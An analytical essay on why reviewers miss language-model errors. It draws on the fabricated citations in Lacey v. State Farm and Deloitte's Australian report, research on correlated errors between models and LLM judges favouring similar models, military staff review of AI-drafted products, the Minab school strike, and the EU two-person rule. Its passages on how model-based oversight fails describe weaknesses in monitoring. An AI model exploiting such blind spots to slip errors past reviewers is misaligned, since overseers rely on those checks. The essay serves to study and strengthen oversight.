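Jackie Lacey sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the insurer could withhold. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to deal with the dispute. In April 2025 he received a ten-page brief from Lacey's lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were invented.

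The federal trial court, C.D. Cal. (2025), published Wilner's order together with the lawyers' sworn statements, which describe the chain of review:

| Lawyer | Knew about the AI? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Senior partner, Ellis George | Yes | Prepared an outline with AI tools, later approved the draft, and assumed that others had checked the citations |
| Associate, K&L Gates | No | Wrote the draft, and checked the cases he had found himself but not those from the outline |
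| Partner, K&L Gates | No | Made general comments on the draft, and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing |

An Ellis George associate also worked on the revisions. Several people reviewed the brief, but as far as Wilner could establish, nobody at either firm checked the outline's citations before filing.

The senior partner was preparing for another trial and had used Google Gemini and two products for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research tool. He could not tell whether one of the tools had produced the errors or he had made some of them himself while copying out his notes. The K&L Gates associate had once worked at Ellis George and believed the outline's citations had already passed a check there. People in the laboratory experiments also checked less carefully after a first checker who seemed reliable.

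Wilner found the problem because he wanted to read the cases. He looked up several on Westlaw, a legal database, and could not find one of them or a long quotation attributed to another. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a new version that fixed those two items but left about half a dozen other AI errors, including the second invented case. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had thought the errors were probably limited to those Wilner had found.

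That was a bad inference, because two serious errors among a handful of citations suggest more among the rest. An adequate check would have taken little work. Nine of the 27 citations were bad, so anyone who looked up five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one error and a 34% chance of finding at least one of the two invented cases.

Wilner then required one of the partners to check every citation. Both partners and the K&L Gates associate swore that they had done so, but their lists of corrections are nearly identical. All three lists cite page 477 of a decision for words that Wilner had found on page 483. They also substitute the same Ohio case and cite it to volume 9 of the state's reports, although it is in volume 91. The senior partner stated that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. The three lists therefore provide much less assurance than three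 independent checks would.

Wilner struck out the briefs and denied Lacey's request for access to documents. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 was towards the insurer's costs. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer. He considered the lawyers reckless and thought the worst part may have been sending the second version without mentioning AI.

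The lawyers said in their defence that the brief misstated no law. Wilner agreed that the fabrications were close to correct on the substance, though he gave the point no weight. It matters a great deal for designing a review, because a lawyer who checked only whether the argument sounded right would have found little to object to. A second reader is likely to miss plausible errors like these unless they open the source.

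### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist and attributed words to a judge that do not appear in the court order it cited.

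Deloitte (2025) explained how this happened in a letter to the Department of Finance. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse software code. Shortly before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, staff supplied the full source list, the draft citations and a style guide.

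Emails and checklists that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law make it possible to reconstruct most of the reviews:

| When | Who checked | What they checked | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Deloitte's staff | The AI tools' output | Some of the errors |
| 1 July 2025 | The department | Web links and page numbers | The invented sources |
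| 22 August | Deloitte | The sources that a journalist had queried | The invented quotation and other faulty references |
| After 22 August | The department | Every reference, against the original where possible | Some repeated errors |
| By 26 September | Deloitte, under its Chief Risk Officer | The whole report and an earlier statement | Points corrected in February 2026 |

On 1 July, a department official checked the footnotes as far as number 138 and listed twelve problems. Nine were broken links, several caused by a stray space in a web address, and three concerned page numbers. The invented books and articles had no links, so testing links could not expose them. The department also had little time for a deeper check, because comments were due by the end of the next day and the final report two days after that.

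Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models imitate the signs of expertise, including citations, and state invented content as fluently as fact. A reviewer used to human drafts may treat a properly formatted reference as a sign of care, but a reference formatted by a model doesn't show that anyone has read the source.

Fortune (2025) reports that a researcher named Rudge found the apparent AI errors, which the *Australian Financial Review* first reported in August. By the time the newspaper contacted the department, one legal scholar cited in the report had confirmed that two books listed under her name did not exist.

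Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. Five days later the journalist pointed out the invented quotation, which was in a summary of a court case in the body of the report. As in the Lacey case, the first correction covered little more than the errors an outsider had already found.

Some of the replacements are also odd. A real article about the structure of Australia's information commissioner replaced an invented one, attributed to the same author, about lessons from the social security system. If a source can be swapped for another without changing the sentence that cites it, the sentence probably did not depend on either.

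The department's later check was much more thorough. Officials marked about 46 of some 140 reference entries in the final report for review. Many of the problems were small, such as a wrong date or a missing co-author, but officials also could not find ten works that the journalist's first query had not mentioned, which does not prove that those works were invented. The check was still inconsistent. Five footnotes in the report give the same wrong number for an ombudsman's report, but officials flagged only three of them and marked the other two as accurate.

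In its September letter, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies, and had corrected some errors but not all. In October its chief executive apologised to the department by letter and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the reviewers followed the process and still missed invented books, the process was weak, but if they skipped it, the case is little evidence of how well the process works. Deloitte did not say in either letter how many people had reviewed the citations or whether any of them had opened the sources.

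The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Deloitte told the finance department that its client knew the cause of the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replied that nobody had told it AI was responsible, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), an account of Senate hearings in December, reports that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

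According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, people reviewed the September version and its citations without using AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another set of corrections made later, on 3 February 2026, though these may not have been AI errors. Deloitte and the department have both maintained that the recommendations stand.

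### Which kind of independence was missing

A reviewer of a language-model text needs access to the sources, should know that a model helped to write it, and has to be clearly responsible for checking the facts. The two cases fell short in different ways:

| | Lacey v. State Farm | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the sources | Available but unused | Available but unused until a journalist asked |
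| Knowledge of the AI | Only the senior partner at Ellis George is known to have had it | Deloitte's staff had it, but the department knew only about the code analysis |
| Responsibility for checking | Each firm relied on the other | Deloitte's, while the department looked at formatting |

Telling the reviewers about the AI might have helped, since second readers in the Strasbourg breast-screening experiment corrected more errors when they knew who had read first. But knowing that sources should be checked was not enough in either case. The senior partner had read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew that he should double-check his sources, and Deloitte had trained its team to compare AI output with source materials.

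Unclear responsibility seems to have mattered most in the Lacey case. K&L Gates later argued that it had not signed or filed the brief, while Ellis George argued that its partner had expected the people drafting it to check the citations. This resembles social loafing, although the lawyers may have been working hard on other parts of the brief. Responsibility was clearer in the Deloitte case, where the problem, at least on the department's side, was what the reviewers looked at.

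Neither case is good evidence that two careful people share blind spots. The Lacey reviewers never looked up the invented cases, and the same is probably true of the department's officials in July. Another reviewer with the same assumptions would have added little, but one person told to open every source would probably have caught most of the inventions.

### When the second reviewer is a language model

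Opening every source is slow, so an organisation may ask another language model to check the draft. A staff reviewer may also paste the draft into a chatbot without saying so and pass on its output. The organisation then believes it has a human check when it may have little more than the output of a second model. That second check is less useful if both models make the same mistakes.

Researchers can measure this by giving both models the same questions and comparing their errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, so they will match in this sense on 82%. A measure called error consistency shows how far the real figure exceeds that baseline:

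**error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

A score of zero means that the models share errors no more often than chance predicts, and a score of one means that they fail on exactly the same questions. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, the score is 0.12 divided by 0.18, or about 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance, so the second model misses 70% of the first one's errors.

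This measure treats two different wrong answers as the same kind of failure, even though a reviewer can tell that something is wrong when two models give different answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that distinguishes between matching and different wrong answers. For each multiple-choice question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the results, which gives the chance that their answers would match. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies as the pair, but whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

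By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A language model acting as a judge also gave higher scores to models that resembled it. A model may therefore be lenient when it reviews text from a similar model, which is also when its approval is least informative.

Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures, so changing supplier offers only partial protection.

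The two invented models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and on 7% they are both wrong. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is wrong 4.6% of the time. It would be wrong only 0.4% of the time if their errors were independent and their wrong answers random. The second model is still useful, because agreement lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.6%, but a reader who treats agreement as near-proof will be wrong about eleven times as often as expected.

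These studies mostly used test questions with a fixed set of answers, and companies have released much stronger models since. The trend Goel and colleagues found suggests that newer models may share a larger proportion of their errors, although they make fewer of them. Reviewing a draft also differs from answering a question, because the reviewing model is given the first model's answer, which could mislead it or give it something specific to check.

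Ibrahim and colleagues counted an incident as overreliance only if three language models all classified it that way, and one of the researchers then validated the ratings. Requiring unanimity removes many false positives but gives less protection against mistakes that all three models make. Such shared mistakes may be more likely here because two of the three models came from OpenAI.

### Checks with a different source of evidence

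Model reviewers can be useful even when their errors correlate with those of the model they check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code written by ChatGPT. The critic was closely related to ChatGPT, but it caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. It also reported nonexistent bugs. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

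Code contains most of what a reviewer needs to find a bug, but nothing in a sentence citing an invented court case shows that the case doesn't exist. A model that checks from memory whether the case exists uses the same kind of knowledge that produced the invention. If it searches a legal database and reads the result, its answer depends on evidence outside the control of the model that invented the case. Wilner searched without AI, first for the citation and then for the parties' names, and found nothing.

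An even simpler tool might have exposed many of Deloitte's errors. The staff had given the AI a complete source list, so a text comparison between that list and the finished footnotes would have shown any title the AI had altered or added. This would have worked only if the original list was accurate, and it would not have caught the invented quotation. But fatigue, trust in colleagues and plausible titles don't affect a text comparison, so the errors it misses have little in common with those a human reader misses.

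People in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment often gave up a correct answer when three AI advisers all disagreed with them, and a reviewer who consults several chatbots could do the same. Asking each model for the passage that supports its claim, and then reading that passage in the original, would give the reviewer better evidence than the number of models that agree.

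## Adding staff reviewers to military language-model products

A military headquarters produces many documents that a language model could draft. Its intelligence staff condense hundreds of reports into a short summary, and its planners write courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists uses suggested by Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, including analysing large amounts of data to support strategic decisions. The paper also cites earlier work by researchers who see value in such models only as aids to human operators.

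American forces already use a language model for part of this work. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that they used Anthropic's Claude with the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-enabled intelligence and targeting software, to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Claude did not directly create targets.

### From the model to the commander

In a typical headquarters, the officer who prompted the model would correct its draft and pass it to the head of their section. Others with a stake, such as operations, logistics and the legal adviser, would then comment, and a chief of staff would decide what reaches the commander. For a proposed target, American practice adds two formal steps. Intelligence staff vet the information behind the target, and the command then validates the target, which includes checking that a strike would be lawful.

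Five or six people may review a draft, but they don't all check the same things. The lawyer assumes that the intelligence section has identified the building correctly, and the logistics officer looks mainly at fuel and transport. If only one reviewer is supposed to check the facts, the other reviews don't add a second check of them.

Official guidance gives little detail on how many people should review a language model's drafts. In its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it set no number of reviewers and did not cover staff drafts. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems to show how much an organisation's own rules matter. In their account, the Army's procedures for its Patriot missiles created a bias towards trusting the system, while the Navy's procedures for Aegis favoured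 the human, and both led to harm. They recommend that organisations review such policies regularly as the technology changes, but they do not test different numbers of reviewers.

### What the Air Force experiments measured

No known study compares one staff reviewer with several on a military language-model product, or measures the share of a model's errors that such reviewers catch. The nearest evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, in which software and human staff worked on the same planning problems. Published accounts describe the software as AI or algorithms, and it may not have included language models.

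Air University, the Air Force's education centre, reported that in DASH-2, held in 2025, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The programs were about as accurate as people. A single change to one program's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff but that some of its plans would not have worked. An Air Force general told reporters that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

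The next experiment, DASH-3, produced much better results. Nellis Air Force Base reports that the best software took under a minute to produce each course of action, and that 97% were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. This compares the best program with ordinary human performance, so it probably overstates the software's advantage, but the gap is large.

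None of these figures measures how many bad plans a reviewer would catch, but they suggest why reviewing will be hard. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours, so software will have to choose which plans people see, and nobody will check the ones it discards. Even if 97% of the 6,000 were valid, 180 would be invalid.

Only about one in 33 such plans would be bad. Military reviewers might overlook many of the bad ones, as people did when they checked circuit boards after the highly reliable robot in the Berlin experiment. Better software would make this problem worse by making errors rarer, but fewer errors could still reach the commander because there would be fewer to catch.

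The type of error matters as much as the number, because some errors are easier for reviewers to spot. The officer in charge of DASH-3 said his team saw no hallucinations (content the software had invented). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. If a plan lists distances and fuel, a reviewer can easily see that an aircraft lacks the fuel to return, but a plan that uses an enemy radar's position from last month may look correct.

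*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compared the legal and moral risks of three language models' military decisions in a simulated crisis. Its results are hard to apply to a real headquarters. Half of the 30 available actions involved force, which may have made the models' choices more aggressive, and the simulation left out random events and uncertain information. The models were also publicly available ones, while an armed force might use one with special training. The benchmark tested the models alone, so it didn't measure how often staff would catch a bad choice.

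### What staff reviewers share

Reviewers in a headquarters usually start from the same draft. If the model has left a report out of its summary, none of them can tell from the draft that it is missing. They also often rely on the same databases as the model. Adding a second language model as a reviewer may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Staff reviewers also share a deadline. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. Adding reviewers doesn't lengthen that window, and if they review the draft in turn, each may have less time than if they worked alone.

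A large team can fail under time pressure even when no AI is involved. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. This was the opposite of automation bias, but many people in one room still acted on the same false belief.

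Reviewers usually know each other's rank and verdict. A draft that moves up the chain arrives with the approval of everyone below, and a senior officer may take those approvals to mean that someone opened the sources. If a colonel has already endorsed the draft, a captain may hesitate to object. No study has measured these effects on language-model drafts, but the Scottish screening records and Berman's cockpit observations make them plausible.

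A headquarters could weaken the influence of rank by having two reviewers record their verdicts before seeing each other's, as in blinded double reading. Its software could also log which sources each reviewer opened, so that reviewers would receive individual feedback. Such feedback reduced loafing in the Berlin experiments. Neither measure helps if both reviewers have only the draft and not its sources.

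### Reading the draft or checking the sources

Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 errors. A reviewer could find 60 of them, such as a total that doesn't match its parts or a military unit listed in two places at once, by reading the drafts alone. To find the other 40, such as a wrong date, a missing caveat or a misread report, the reviewer would have to compare the drafts with their sources.

This example assumes that a reviewer who reads only the draft catches 70% of the errors visible in it and none of the others, while a reviewer who works from the sources catches 70% of both kinds. It also assumes that reviewers miss errors independently of one another, which favors larger teams.

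| Who reviews | Visible errors caught, out of 60 | Source errors caught, out of 40 | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reading the draft | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Two people reading the draft | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Three people reading the draft | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Any number reading the draft | at most 60 | 0 | at most 60 |
| One person working from the sources | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| One reading the draft and one working from the sources | 55 | 28 | 83 |

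The second draft reader finds 13 more errors, and the third finds only about four more. One person working from the sources finds more errors than any number of draft readers could.

Checking sources takes much longer than reading a draft, but even a partial check helps. Suppose one reviewer reads the whole draft and checks a random sample of its claims against the sources. Checking 45% of the claims would catch as many errors as adding a second draft reader, and checking 65% would catch more than an unlimited number of draft readers. Whether this takes less time than adding draft readers depends on how long each source takes to find and read.

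The result also depends on the split between the two kinds of error. If only ten of the 100 errors were hidden in the sources, two draft readers would catch 82 and one source checker would still catch 70. The two draft readers catch more whenever fewer than about 23 errors are hidden. Nobody has published this split for military drafts, so a headquarters would need to measure it on a sample of its own drafts before deciding how to use its reviewers.

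Sources can also be wrong. If 20 of the 40 hidden errors were in the sources, comparing the draft with those sources would not reveal them. The source checker would then find 56 errors in all, barely more than two draft readers would. Catching the errors in the sources would take new evidence, such as a recent satellite image in place of an old database entry.

### Specialists and appointed dissenters

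The example treats reviewers as interchangeable, but members of a military staff have different expertise. An engineer may know that a bridge in the plan can't carry tanks, and an analyst who has followed a town for years may remember that a barracks closed. Their own knowledge lets them catch errors that can't be seen from the draft alone, so the limit of 60 no longer applies. Suppose the 40 hidden errors fall equally into four fields, and each of three draft readers is a specialist who catches 70% of the hidden errors in a different field. Together they would find 21 hidden errors and 58 visible ones, for a total of 79, compared with 70 for the lone source checker.

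This is a good reason to choose reviewers from different fields, but their knowledge helps only if they share it. Most of the unaided groups in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment failed to choose the best candidate, although their members together knew enough to do so. Those participants had no military ranks to inhibit them, so a headquarters might have more trouble getting people to speak.

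Some armed forces also appoint people to disagree. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to argue against its own analysts' assessments. There is little evidence that such roles help people catch errors in machine-made advice, as the experiment with a language model as devil's advocate showed. An appointed dissenter who has the same draft as everyone else can question its reasoning, but may be unable to tell that a fact is wrong.

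*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a strategy for reducing civilian harm that the Defense Department launched in 2022 and the Trump administration ended in 2025. The strategy called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps to show commanders where civilians were. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. These officials know the work well, but some may have been attached to the programme, and no comparison of operations with and without it is available to test their claim.

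Specialists may also hesitate if they think they will lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026, Cohen describes an earlier assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. It contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. After the press reported this, the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were angry with the agency's leaders, according to a source, and its director later lost his post. This does not prove that he lost it because of the assessment, but other analysts could easily draw that conclusion.

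### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike is strong. According to Just Security, a legal and policy journal, munitions experts found that fragments at the site were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks. Several news outlets have reported that a preliminary American military inquiry also found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information about the target.

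The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that was once part of the base. The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) reports that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by China's Xinhua news agency, adds that images from 2016 show a separate entrance to the school. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in its yard. A reviewer with a recent image would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

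Much less is certain about the people who reviewed the target. Most of the details come from anonymous sources, and Kaine (2026), a US senator who wrote to Hegseth in July to demand answers, relied on press reports for the earliest warning:

| When | Reported review step | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An analyst questioned whether the building was part of the base, but it stayed on the target list and later reviews revalidated it | Kaine, citing press reports |
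| Before the strike | Two databases warned that information on targets in Iran needed updating, and senior commanders went ahead | Yuan, citing CNN's sources |
| Within a week of the strike | Analysts completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment | Cohen's sources |
| April | An investigator from outside US Central Command, which ran the war, submitted a report to it | Cohen, citing members of Congress and an official |
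| By early July | Nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence | Cohen's sources |

If these accounts are right, the faulty target passed several reviews, but it is unclear how many were independent. If the reviewers all consulted the same old database entry, they only repeated one check. Kaine asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to report doubts and for others to review a target afterwards, which suggests that Congress doesn't know what those procedures are.

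Someone had reportedly noticed a problem with this building, and the databases had flagged that the information was old, so the failure seems different from a shared blind spot. Cohen's sources say that commanders rushing to provide targets bypassed the database warnings for "expediency". According to Yuan, staff under pressure updated the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and had not reached many of the others when the war began. Another reviewer might have raised the same alarm, but to stop the strike, that person would have needed the authority to hold a target until someone had updated it.

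AI's role in the school strike is disputed. The Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when journalists asked that month whether AI had played a part, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment. No public evidence shows that a language model drafted or summarised anything about the school, so the strike can't count as a case of staff missing a language model's error.

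Officials also disagree about the missing third stage of the damage assessment. Cohen's sources say that skipping this stage was unprecedented for such a notable strike and that it could have been done during the investigation. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigation had to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. The official also said that Central Command needed more time after receiving the report in April because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

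The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) had reported a plan to hold them back until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report, though he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have been responsible.

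In March, before the findings were out, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copied existing tasks could speed up that type of error. He thought checking the result afterwards mattered most. Without such checks, a headquarters can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the investigators learned from their interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

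### The European two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires a second checker only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner's face.

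The rule also does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because these fields are the most likely to use such systems. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed it to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

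The Act does not apply to armed forces when they use a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could still copy the rule requiring two separate confirmations, which would be stricter than having one officer countersign another's approval. The word "separately" suggests that each person should make their own assessment, although the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict.

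But the rule wouldn't solve two of the problems described above. It applies only when the system reports a match, so it wouldn't help when the system misses a person or target. It also doesn't require the two people to use different evidence. Two officers could separately compare the Minab target with the same outdated database entry, and both would confirm that the building was part of a naval base.
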